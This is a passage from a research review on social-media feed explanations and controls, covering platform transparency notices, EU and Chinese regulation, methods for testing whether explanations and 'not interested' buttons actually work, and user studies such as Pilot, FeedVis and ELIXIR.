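| Ranking and recommendation | 114 | 10 (9%) | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
| Advertising | 67 | 24 (36%) | 17 (25%) | 0 |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 4 (14%) | 4 (14%) | 9 (31%) |

Guo and Wei conclude that notices about ranking are less often visible, traceable or contestable than notices about moderation or advertising. Their counts support this for visibility and traceability. For contestability, the counts support it only in comparison with moderation, because none of the 67 advertising notices offered a way to contest anything.

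"Traceable" here means that the notice links to a history, a log or a public repository, such as a library of advertisements. The notice doesn't have to trace the rules and scores behind a particular post. A link to a user's watch history would count even if she couldn't tell which of 5,000 videos affected the ranking. The share of ranking notices that would let her check a reason is therefore probably lower than 7%.

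The low figure for contestability is less worrying. People need an appeal when a moderator has removed their post, but a user who is tired of seeing football needs a working control, which would be faster than an appeal.

Controls were more common than appeals. Of the 210 notices, 29% let users act on the content, for example by hiding it, and 11% let them change a preference. But 86% of the notices that offered some action didn't state its scope or duration. A user who taps "see less" usually can't tell whether this affects one post, a topic or an advertiser, or for how long. Only 9% of notices, such as Instagram's interest labels, both appeared beside the decision and offered an action.

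Users typically needed two actions to reach notices in menus, four to reach those in settings, and five to reach policy pages. Guo and Wei call this "compliance by displacement", because a company can publish an explanation but put it where hardly anyone will read it.

These percentages describe the notices regardless of how often people see them, so a label that appears on every tenth post counts the same as a page that nobody opens. Guo and Wei don't report a rate of agreement between coders, and they treat the counts as a snapshot because apps differ by region, device and account. They didn't assess whether the explanations were true.

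*Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 515 American adults, who sent in screenshots and descriptions of notices from their own feeds. Most of the notices referred to the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or sponsorship. In their written answers, participants criticised the algorithms and called for more transparency. Because the survey asked about notices, it can't show how many participants would have spotted them unprompted.

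### Describing the system or explaining the post

*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) distinguishes documentation of a whole system from documentation that software generates for each user. This distinction helps in reading the law, because most legal duties concern the whole system.

In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information, identify the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. Because terms and conditions are the same for every reader, a platform can comply by giving a general account, without explaining why a particular person saw a particular post.

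Meta's "system cards" are accounts of this kind. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) presented them as a way to be more open about how its systems rank content. One card, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, lists the predictions that influence ranking and the signals behind each. One prediction, of how informative a post is, relies on a signal from a language model. A reader learns that Instagram makes this prediction, but not what it predicted for a particular post or how much that affected the post's ranking.

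The same Act requires far more when the post is an advertisement. Under Article 26, platforms must give users meaningful information about why they are seeing each ad, make it easily accessible from the ad and, where applicable, explain how to change the parameters used to target them. This is close to a legal definition of an actionable per-item explanation. When a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its terms, Article 17 requires it to give a specific statement of reasons to the person who posted it, but not to readers whose feeds have lost the post.

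These differences fit the pattern in the 210 notices. Guo and Wei suggest that advertising notices are more traceable partly because of established disclosure systems, such as the ad libraries that the Act requires of the largest platforms. Companies have built per-item explanations where they had to, which suggests that ranking notices are sparse for reasons other than technical difficulty. Ads are easier to explain, though, because the advertiser chose much of the audience from a list.

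### Choosing a feed and deleting a tag

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act also gives users some control by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms usually comply by offering a chronological feed of followed accounts. Users need almost no explanation of why a post appears there, since the feed shows only recent posts from accounts they follow. But it doesn't help users who want to correct their recommendations rather than turn them off.

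Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several versions of a feed to let users easily reach that choice from the feed itself and change it at any time. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, a court in Amsterdam applied these rules in October 2025 and required the company to make its non-profiled feeds easy to reach and to keep users' choices in force. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the court treated Meta's practice of switching people back to the profiled feed as a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users. The ruling in effect applies the second condition of actionable transparency to one setting, because if Meta reverses a user's choice, that choice doesn't have the effect the screen implies.

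The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising repository and researchers' access to data. The decision didn't settle how much detail a description of a feed's main parameters must contain.

China's rules give users more control over their stored preferences. The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services to publish the basic principles and main mechanisms of their recommendation systems. Services must also let people turn off personalised recommendations, and select or delete the tags about them that the system uses. A duty to explain applies when an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests, so it is unlikely to cover a case such as an unwanted football video.

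The Provisions do not specify how much deleting a tag must change the feed, so they let users see their stored tags without guaranteeing that edits to them will have a matching effect.

American proposals address that gap more directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's Better Feeds model bill, quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion, would require platforms to let users state their preferences "expressly and unambiguously" and to take "all reasonable steps" to make the output consistent with them. The institute also recommends public holdout tests, which keep some users on an older version so that outsiders can measure a change's effects. Tech and Social Cohesion says Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act similarly requires accessible controls and limits optimisation that ignores them. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for children without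 a parent's consent, but these laws don't require platforms to explain why a post appears.

A duty to honour preferences would help most users more than further disclosure of ranking parameters. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for less distressing medical content more than 100 times and continued to receive it. A description of the ranking system would not have helped. Under the model bill's wording, regulators would still have to decide what counts as consistent, and they would need tests like those for edit fidelity. The bill could also leave users with a feed that responds to them for reasons they can't see.

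### Why platforms disclose so little

Companies give several reasons for limiting disclosure, and Stray and colleagues accept that some are legitimate. But most of these reasons arose in debates about releasing code and data to researchers, and they apply differently to a line of text that only one user sees.

**Privacy** is the objection companies raised most after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Stray and colleagues reply that researchers rarely need to identify individuals, and that *differential privacy*, which adds calculated noise to statistics, can protect people in large datasets. They add that companies can use privacy as an excuse. The objection is weaker for per-item explanations, which mostly contain information about the user herself. It still applies when the true reason is a friend's behaviour,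 but the feed can then write "people you follow watched this" without naming anyone.

An explanation that contains too many numbers can reveal **trade secrets**. If each notice on X gave the probabilities of all fifteen predicted actions and the total score before later adjustments, a competitor could work out the weights from as few as fifteen sufficiently different posts. A notice reveals none of those numbers if it only names the user's rule, or the user's past "like" whose removal would change the result. When users set the weights themselves, as in Pilot, the weights are not a trade secret.

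A better objection is that explanations could help people game the feed. Stray and colleagues warn that open code might help people manipulate a system, and spammers can open accounts to read the explanations. If they learn that the word "climate" earns two points, they may add it to every post. But many would guess that anyway, and a reader who can see which word matched can narrow her rule or exclude the author. Revealing the signals that detect spam or coordinated accounts is riskier, and a feed can reasonably leave those out of its explanations.

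How complex an explanation needs to be depends partly on what it explains. No single algorithm runs a large feed, and Stray and colleagues point out that giving a type of content a high weight doesn't mean people will see much of it, because that also depends on how much of it others post. Meta warns in *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* that the models and their signals change frequently. These are good reasons to doubt that any description of the whole system will stay both complete and readable. They are weaker objections to explaining one post, because a trace or a deletion test can support that explanation without a description of the whole model.

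Stray and colleagues suspect that much of the resistance comes from wanting to avoid embarrassment, and they mention Meta executives who worried about revealing too much. Their proposal goes further than any notice described here. A platform would show each user the interests and attributes it had inferred about her, the actions that led to those inferences, and the source of any outside data, and would let her correct the list.

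Social Media Today argues that recommendations drive Meta's gains in engagement, and that the company can offer controls at little risk because it expects few people to use them. Ammon News, reprinting TechCrunch, presents the same controls as a way to increase engagement by showing people what they want. If stated preferences raise engagement, Meta has good reason to give users' edits a strong effect. If they lower it, Meta can quietly reduce the weight it gives those preferences, and the European duties to describe a system's main parameters would not necessarily let a user notice.

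## Testing whether an explanation is true and its control works

A user who deletes "Running" from her interests and keeps seeing running videos can't tell whether the edit failed or hasn't taken effect yet. Someone who can rerun the feed can find out by deleting the entry, ranking the same posts again and comparing the two rankings. Outsiders can't do this on a closed platform, but they can learn a lot from test accounts.

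### Removing the cause, then keeping only the cause

*Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches what decided the outcome. To test it, a builder needs a random sample of explained posts, the saved pool, settings and time for each one, and a fixed definition of "in the feed", such as the first 20 places.

The first test is to remove the cause that an explanation names and rerun the ranker. By this test, the explanation "here because of your climate rule" is true of post C in the five-post example but false of post A.

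The second test checks whether the named cause was enough on its own by keeping it and removing all the others. The tester also needs a run with every cause removed, because otherwise a post like A, which appears even with no rules on, would pass.

Longer explanations pass the first test more easily, because removing more causes is more likely to remove the post. Testers should therefore report how many causes each explanation names. Liu and colleagues reported this number when they retrained recommenders to check ACCENT's explanations. With film-rating data, the explanations that passed named about ten past actions each, which is too many to fit in a line under a post.

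Both tests also need a rerun in which nothing changes. In a deterministic feed like Pilot, any difference from the original list points to a bug or an unsaved input. In feeds with some randomness, a few posts will drop out of the list even though nothing changed.

### An audit of 200 posts

Suppose a builder samples 200 posts whose explanations each name one rule. For each post, the builder reruns the feed with the named rule deleted, then again with nothing deleted.

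| Run | Posts that left | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| named rule deleted | 130 of 200 | 65% | 58–72% |
| nothing deleted | 20 of 200 | 10% | 6–14% |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for a proportion:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

For the first row, that is 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 0.65 ± 0.066.

Deleting the named rule raised the departure rate by 55 points, far more than chance could explain, so the explanations do contain real information about the ranking. But 65% is too high an estimate of how many are true, because some posts with false explanations also left by chance. If *t* is the true share and a post with a false explanation has a 10% chance of leaving, then

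t + 0.10 × (1 − t) = 0.65

which gives t ≈ 0.61. About 122 explanations were true and 78 were false, and 8 of the false ones passed by luck. This assumes that deleting a true cause always removes the post.

It also helps if the builder deletes, at random, one of the user's rules that the explanation didn't name. If 30 of the 200 posts then leave the feed, the difference between deleting named rules and arbitrary ones is 50 percentage points, not 55.

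The overall rate can hide a fault in one part of the system. For example, 90 of 100 posts might leave the feed when the named rule matches an exact word, but only 40 of 100 when it matches an inferred topic. The builder would then know to check how the system uses topics.

The interval also assumes that the 200 posts are independent. If they came from ten users with 20 posts each, one user's odd set of rules could produce 20 failures, and the real uncertainty would be larger. Taking one post from each of 200 users avoids this.

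### Measuring what an edit does later

The deletion test uses posts the feed has already collected, but edit fidelity concerns later posts, so measuring it requires two copies of the same account. The tester edits a preference on one copy, treats both identically afterwards, and records which posts each receives.

Suppose football makes up 20% of the feed on both copies, and the tester asks for less of it on one. A week later, football is down to 8% on the edited copy, but it has also fallen to 15% on the unedited copy because the season has ended. The edit accounts for 7 points of the 12-point drop, but without the unedited copy the tester would have attributed all 12 to the edit.

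The tester should then compare the result with the wording of the edit. "Never show football" should bring the share of football posts to zero, while "less football" should only reduce it. Neither edit should noticeably reduce the cooking posts in the user's feed. The tester should repeat the measurement after a day, a week and a month, since an early effect may not last.

A builder can also test many edits and count how many moved the feed in the requested direction. An edit that does nothing will still seem to work about half the time, so the baseline is about 50%. If 26 of 40 edits move the feed the right way, the rate is again 65%, but its interval runs from about 50% to 80%, which makes it much weaker evidence than the same rate in the audit of 200 posts.

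### TikTok's reasons and its "Not interested" button

Mousavi and colleagues compared TikTok's explanations with an account's behaviour and found TikTok citing comments the account had never made. They also checked explanations against the videos' metadata. Such comparisons can only disprove a reason. If the account had commented once, the same reason would have matched its record even if the comment had no effect on the feed.

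They also found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". That may be accurate, but it can't explain why TikTok chose this video over another popular one.

A stronger test would compare two accounts that differ only in the action the explanation names. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a way to copy an account and used it to test TikTok's controls. They recorded the data the mobile app sent about one account's viewing, then replayed it from new accounts. When they checked the method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account and considerably more than accounts with no history.

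In each run, an account first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two 1.5% each.

The copies then tried to get rid of the topic. In a first test on cooking, Kaplan and colleagues ran two accounts for each kind of behaviour, with 200 videos per account.

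| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| kept watching them | 30.5% |
| skipped them | 16% |
| marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no personalisation. The button cut cooking videos by 84% compared with watching them. Someone tired of cooking videos would probably skip them anyway, and compared with skipping, the reduction was 70%.

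In ten of the fifteen fuller runs (five per topic), the button beat skipping by a statistically significant margin, even though the accounts watched each video before marking it, which also gave TikTok a sign of interest.

In the last phase, some copies started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the copies that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than those that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the "Not interested" button. TikTok could reasonably have treated the new viewing as renewed interest, so the relapses don't show that the button's effect fades by itself. But someone trying to stop gambling may want a setting that holds even when she gives in and watches a betting video, and the button doesn't reliably provide one.

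The test accounts also behaved more consistently than people do, following one topic and repeatedly rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what users expect.

### Two verdicts on the same YouTube button

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) also used automated accounts. Each one watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics and then repeated a single strategy for getting rid of such videos. The strategies included disliking videos, deleting them from the watch history and pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". Control accounts only refreshed the homepage. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average. None of the strategies significantly reduced recommendations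 on the topic beside a playing video.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested the same controls with real users and reached a much more negative conclusion. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers contributed data. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a randomly chosen control group, nothing. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a rejected video with a later recommendation, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest.

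| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Engadget reported these percentages. So the button that removed 88% of unwanted recommendations in one study prevented only 11% in the other.

The difference probably comes mostly from how the button was used. The automated accounts pressed it every time they found their topic on the homepage and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video on any subject, watch something similar an hour later and use YouTube's own buttons too. Mozilla also counted recommendations shown beside playing videos, where the first study found that the button had little effect. The 11% is therefore a better guide than the 88% to what the button does in ordinary use, though persistent use can achieve something closer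 to the 88%.

Mozilla also found that recommendations resembling a rejected video became rarer over the following weeks. Without a control group, it could easily have looked as if the buttons were slowly taking effect, but their effect relative to the control group didn't change significantly. Mozilla suggests that popular content had changed, or that YouTube's estimate of a user's interests fades.

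"Don't recommend channel" is easier to judge because its name implies that it filters out the channel. It cut the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%. A working filter should have cut it to zero, although Mozilla can't rule out that some people later watched the channel, giving YouTube a reason to recommend it again.

Many people never test a control because they don't know it exists. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" control.

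### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier studies of what drives TikTok's recommendations. The work took about nine person-months. One study's published code was incomplete, another's was unavailable, and TikTok's web pages changed several times during the project.

The results also differed. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier studies, named liking and following as the main drivers of recommendations, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its system, but the methods may also explain the difference. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing, so the recommender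 may never have received them.

The size of the difference also depended on the measure. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds from most of the other countries tested were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. On a looser measure, they were about 65% similar to American feeds, compared with 80–90% similarity among American feeds.

Their most useful result for other auditors is that when two accounts did exactly the same things, the hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with 35% in a 2022 study. An auditor who changed a setting on one of two accounts and then found a 10% overlap might think the setting had greatly changed the feed, even though the overlap is just as low when no setting is changed.

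Missing likes can't explain why TikTok credited an account with comments it never made, so that result is still valid for TikTok at the time. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the website's problem by using the mobile app, and they compared accounts running at the same time, but their percentages describe only one version of TikTok. The YouTube figures date from around 2022 and are a poor guide to what its buttons do now. The audit designs remain more useful than the figures, and a regulator could reuse them every few months.

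Even a well-designed audit can lose much of its data. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, only 323 of 567 attempted experiments met the researchers' quality standard. Some failed because phones lost their connection or TikTok flagged an account as a bot. Auditors should report such losses because the remaining accounts may not be typical.

### Placebo controls and the trouble with ratings

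People can be satisfied with a control that does none of what it promises, so asking users whether an explanation is accurate or a control works is not a reliable test, although it would take much less work.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people a Twitter feed with a slider to set how popular its posts should be. In one version the slider only shuffled the posts, but its users still rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people without a slider did. A setting like this, which raises satisfaction without changing the feed in the way its label describes, is a *placebo control*.

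Some of the same researchers later found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found little effect.

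The original slider may have had a real benefit. In 2018 people saw ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave them new posts to read, whereas in 2025 they could scroll for more. Only 28% of people who had the placebo slider in the later study used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, and Hsu and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they expected the slider to work.

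Even when the placebo effect is weak, users' ratings of how much control they feel can fail to show whether a control works. People who used the placebo slider felt at least as much in control, on average, as people who used the working one, though both estimates are uncertain. A designer who relied on those ratings couldn't have told which slider was broken. The study also covered only one minute of use, with a slider that responded instantly. It didn't test buttons such as "see less like this", whose effects are delayed and harder to check.

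Ratings of explanations have the same weakness. As described earlier, readers gave their highest scores to explanations of film recommendations from a model that had no information about how the recommender chose the films. Ratings can help a designer choose the clearer of two explanations once both have passed the deletion test. The designer can test whether users understand an explanation by asking them to predict what will happen if the named rule is deleted, then deleting it and comparing the result with their prediction.

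Users' complaints are more useful than their approval, but neither establishes whether a control works. In Mozilla's survey, reported in TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% of participants saw no change after using YouTube's controls and 27.6% said the unwanted recommendations stopped. Neither group could know what their feeds would have contained if they hadn't used the controls.

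### Common faults and how to spot them

| Fault | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| generic reason | the same line appears on unrelated posts | count how often each reason appears, and see whether it also fits posts the feed left out |
| false reason | the post stays after the user removes the named cause, or the record contains no such action | run the deletion test and compare the reason with the user's history |
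| control whose effect fades | unwanted posts drop, then return | compare edited and unedited copies for at least a month |
| effect too slow or small to notice | averages change but the user's screen looks the same | measure how long it takes for a typical session to look different |

When posts return after a control seemed to work, the setting may have expired, or the user's later viewing may have overridden it. To find out which, the auditor can have one edited copy of the account skip every matching post while another starts watching them again. If the posts return on both, the setting has probably expired. One of Mozilla's participants used the controls to stop medical videos and was flooded with them a month later, but a single account can't show which explanation applies.

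Slow and small effects are a problem even when a control works. Goyal and colleagues note that people often can't see how their behaviour affects later recommendations, and that some avoid posts they would otherwise engage with in case doing so changes their feed.

Mozilla's figures show how hard such effects are to detect. In its control group, about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. If "Not interested" prevents 11% of those, the number falls to about 20.5. A user would have to check more than 50,000 recommendations before pressing the button and more than 50,000 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For "Don't recommend channel", with its 43% reduction, the user would need to check about 2,800 before and 2,800 after.

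No one will do that by scrolling, but the feed can count automatically and could show the result beside the setting, as in "medical videos: 4 in your last 500 recommendations, 19 in the 500 before you changed this". The count would also reflect changes unrelated to her edit, so the wording should not attribute the whole drop to the setting unless the builder has compared it with feeds where nobody changed anything.

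## Whether explanations help people refine their feeds

Explaining why an unwanted football post appeared may have five separate outcomes: the user understands why she saw it, trusts the feed more, decides to change a setting, chooses a change that does what she meant, and has a better feed a month later. She can understand why football keeps appearing and never act on it, or act on a true explanation and remove the wrong posts.

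Researchers mostly measure understanding and trust, because they can do so with a questionnaire at the end of a session. Users probably care most about getting a better feed later, but measuring that takes weeks and a comparison group.

### Showing people what their feed leaves out

*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users, 62.5% of whom didn't know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. The researchers then showed them FeedVis, a tool that listed everything their friends had posted and highlighted the stories that Facebook had shown them. A few discovered that friends they had thought were silent or distant had been posting all along.

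FeedVis also let participants rearrange the results. They moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility, but only 17% of the posts. The tool recorded these changes but did not apply them to the real feed.

Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, 13 of them by using Facebook's feed settings for the first time. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by being more selective about which posts they liked. Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 people and lower for six, and one person had stopped using Facebook. People who had already known about the filter reported similar changes, so seeing what it hid probably mattered too.

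The follow-up suggests that an explanation can make people more willing to act. But ten people didn't reply, the rest reported their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group. Eslami and colleagues also didn't test whether people's attempts to steer their feeds worked, and much of the steering was based on people's theories about what a like does.

People can also know that a feed can be steered without knowing when it has gone wrong. *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) compared different ways of explaining the News Feed in an online experiment. All of the explanations made people more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the results were correct or consistent, which users need to do to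 decide that something requires fixing.

*Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012) tested explanation and control separately, using a version of TasteWeights, the music recommender with sliders. Of the 267 people in the study, some adjusted the weights of bands they liked, some adjusted the weights of their friends, and some adjusted nothing. Each person then saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or a graph linking each recommendation to the bands and friends behind it.

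The graph and the sliders each made people feel they understood the system better. In the researchers' statistical model, greater understanding went with a stronger sense of control, which went with higher ratings of the recommendations and more satisfaction. However, people set the weights before they saw the graph, so they couldn't use it to decide which weight to change. That order separated the effects of the graph and the sliders, but it also means the experiment can't show whether explanations lead to better edits.

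### Pilot's three sets of controls

Pilot added explanations and controls to a live social feed. In its first study, seven people spent about an hour building feeds, and all seven felt they had more control over these than over the feeds on their usual platforms. Goyal and colleagues treat this as evidence of how people felt about a short session, not of how they would experience the tool over time.

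In the second study, ten people each tried three sets of controls in a session of about 75 minutes. The ranker stayed the same, and the researchers prepared five sources for each person.

- The basic set let people choose sources and rate each post on a scale of four levels.
- The middle set added keyword and author filters, typed requests and a visible preference store.
- The full set added weights, matching by topic, topic labels to tap on each post, explanations, statistics on each rule's effect, and a history of changes.

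After using each set, participants rated several statements. The table shows how many of the ten agreed.

| Statement | Basic | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could predict what a change would do | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I trusted the system's interpretation | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls interfered with reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Predictability barely changed across the three sets, but people were uncertain for different reasons. With the basic set, they didn't know what a button meant. With the middle set, they didn't know what a rule would match, and with the full set, they didn't know how all the visible rules would combine.

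Trust was lowest with the middle set, where people could see their rules but not the rules' effects. One participant asked for academic papers and got a filter for the word "academic", which few papers contain. People could find out what such a filter did only by continuing to scroll. A visible rule may even reduce trust if it leads the user to expect something specific and the feed doesn't match.

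The numbers are too small to show that the explanations helped. Everyone rated all three sets, so the gap between six and nine means that at least three people changed their answer. Even if exactly three did, all in the same direction, chance would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The full set also added many features at once, so its higher score can't be attributed to the explanations. The topic labels may have helped more, because they let people point to the part of a post they meant.

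The order also mattered, and most people in each group preferred whichever of the middle and full sets they tried first. Everyone started with the basic set, then half tried the middle set next and half the full set. Three of the five who tried the middle set before the full one preferred the middle set, and four of the five who tried the full set before the middle one preferred the full set. Goyal and colleagues think people who went from the full set to the middle one missed what they had just been using.

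### When people opened an explanation

Participants usually noticed faults by reading the feed and turned to the explanations afterwards, if at all. Five said they would open one only when something looked wrong. Six didn't want numbers on posts while they were reading. "If I'm scrolling I'm not trying to do math," one said, but later praised the same explanation for showing how the feed worked.

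Participants were much keener on summaries. One liked seeing how much of the candidate pool the feed was hiding. Another used a list of the most influential rules to establish that the filters, not the weights, were shaping the feed. A third was about to add more filters when they saw in the statistics that an existing one matched nothing. This is a small but direct example of an explanation changing an edit, and the explanation was a count for a whole rule rather than a note on an individual post.

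As mentioned earlier, two participants also wanted to know what a rule change would do, which Pilot's explanations didn't cover.

When something went wrong, people tried different repairs. Five edited the preference store, four reset or reverted their settings, three corrected the language model's interpretation of a request, and three kept reacting to posts, hoping the feed would learn. Three people saw a fault and knew how to fix it but chose not to. The study didn't score the resulting feeds, so it can't show which repairs worked best.

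One participant meant to press "rarely show" on a post but pressed it on the one below. When the unwanted post came back, the participant thought the system had ignored them and said they would tolerate about two more such failures before giving up. An explanation showing that no rule had matched the post would have helped the participant notice the mistake, but only if they had opened it.

### Preference debt

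Goyal and colleagues drew the idea of preference debt from what they saw in this second study. The term refers to the upkeep that stored rules need as they pile up. This debt can grow quickly. In an invented example, a user reacts to two posts a day and each reaction becomes a rule, so after a month she has 60 rules. If the software misread one reaction in five, 12 of them are wrong. The other 48 may still conflict with one another, and checking them all means comparing 1,128 pairs. She made each rule with one tap, but to repair her feed she first has to find out which rules are causing the problem.

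Participants expected this. One predicted that quick reactions would mess up the feed and planned to visit the preference store every couple of days to repair it. Another cleaned up the existing rules before adding any, because they thought adding to bad ones would confuse the system. A third wanted the feed to check occasionally whether they were still happy with it.

These predictions come from a single session, so they can't show how fast the debt grows or whether people would do the upkeep. Explanations should reduce the work by showing which rule caused a fault, but they could add to it if each one comes with a button that creates another rule. It would be safer for the button to edit the rule that caused the fault, and create a new one only when no existing rule fits.

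It also matters which feeds a preference applies to. In the first study, people tied their preferences to particular feeds, and one participant compared this to keeping work and private life apart. A rule someone makes while reading for work can cause problems if the software also applies it to a feed they read for leisure.

### A test in which hardly anyone saw the reasons

*Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest live test here, which had a null result. The researchers worked with Blendle, a Dutch service that selected news articles for its subscribers. They first sent a survey to 541 users. Of the 120 who replied, 65 said it would be useful to know why Blendle had chosen an article, and another 24 said it would be somewhat useful. People who care about explanations may have been more likely to reply.

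For the next 24 days, Blendle offered reasons to one group of users but not to another. The reasons appeared only when someone moved the pointer over a small "i" icon. The group offered reasons opened 0.33% more articles per person, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.77).

Only 9.8% of that group saw a reason, so the test could have missed a sizeable effect on the people who did. Calculated from the reported statistics, the true difference between the groups could have been anywhere from about −2% to nearly +3%. If the reasons had led the 9.8% to open 20% more articles, the group's average would have risen by only about 2%, which is within that range.

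The test measured whether people opened more articles, which doesn't show that their selection improved. A useful explanation might even lead someone to open fewer. The reasons also came with no control for refining the feed. The most common reason was that the editors considered the story one of the day's best, whatever the reader's preferences, which gave readers nothing to adjust. Ter Hoeve and colleagues generated the reasons by rules of thumb, so they were plausible justifications, not records of why the ranker had chosen an article.

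People who ask for explanations in a survey may not look for them later. That fits with what Pilot's participants said about opening one only when something looked wrong. Puzzling posts may still be common enough to make explanations worth having. In the study behind FAIRY, Ghazimatin and colleagues paid 40 people to report items in their Quora and Last.fm feeds that had no obvious connection to them. They reported 2,410, or about three for every hour of use, though they may have looked harder because they were paid.

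### Letting people correct an explanation

In *explanatory debugging*, the system explains a decision and the user corrects the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested it in 2015 on software that sorted messages by topic. The software showed which words led to each decision, and users could change the words and how much each one counted. These users understood the system 52% better than people with an ordinary version and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But the ordinary version lacked both the explanations and the word controls, so the experiment did not separate their effects. The task also differs from refining a feed, because messages have correct topics, while only the user can judge whether her feed is better.

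*ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) applied a similar idea to recommendations and checked whether later recommendations improved. In its example, a recommender suggests *Fight Club* to Alice because she liked *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Brad Pitt, *The Prestige*, which also has a surprise ending, and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. Alice likes Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence. If she only marks *Fight Club* as disliked, her rating doesn't show that violence is the reason.

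ELIXIR instead asks whether she likes what *Fight Club* has in common with each of the three films. She approves of the first two pairs and rejects the third, without having to name violence as the problem. The software represents each film as a list of 20 numbers. It then looks for a single adjustment, *w*, that it can add to every film's list for Alice:

similarity for Alice = cosine similarity of (film 1 + w) and (film 2 + w)

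It sets *w* to make pairs she approved of more similar and pairs she rejected less similar, while keeping the adjustment small. The recommender then uses the new similarities.

Twenty-five computer science students each listed 50 films they liked and rated 30 recommendations. For each recommendation, they also judged five pairings with the films that had contributed most to it. As a control, they judged five pairings with the least similar films on their list, which didn't explain the recommendation. The students then rated new recommendations without knowing in advance which films each version of the recommender would pick.

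| What the recommender learned from | Share of its top five that students liked |
|---|---|
| ratings of the 30 films | 36.8% |
| one explanation pair per film | 59.2% |
| five explanation pairs per film | 51.2% |
| five control pairs per film | 50.4% |
| ratings and five explanation pairs | 54.4% |
| ratings and five control pairs | 48.8% |

Feedback on one explanation pair per film raised the share from about two films in five to about three in five. This feedback involved the same number of judgements as the 30 ratings, so the amount of feedback can't explain the improvement. The share for books rose similarly, from 33.6% to between 52.8% and 60.0%.

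It is less clear how much of this gain came from the explanations. Explanation pairs beat control pairs by only 0.8 percentage points with five pairs per film and no ratings, and by 5.6 points when the recommender also used the ratings. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking people to compare two films, whether or not one explains the other.

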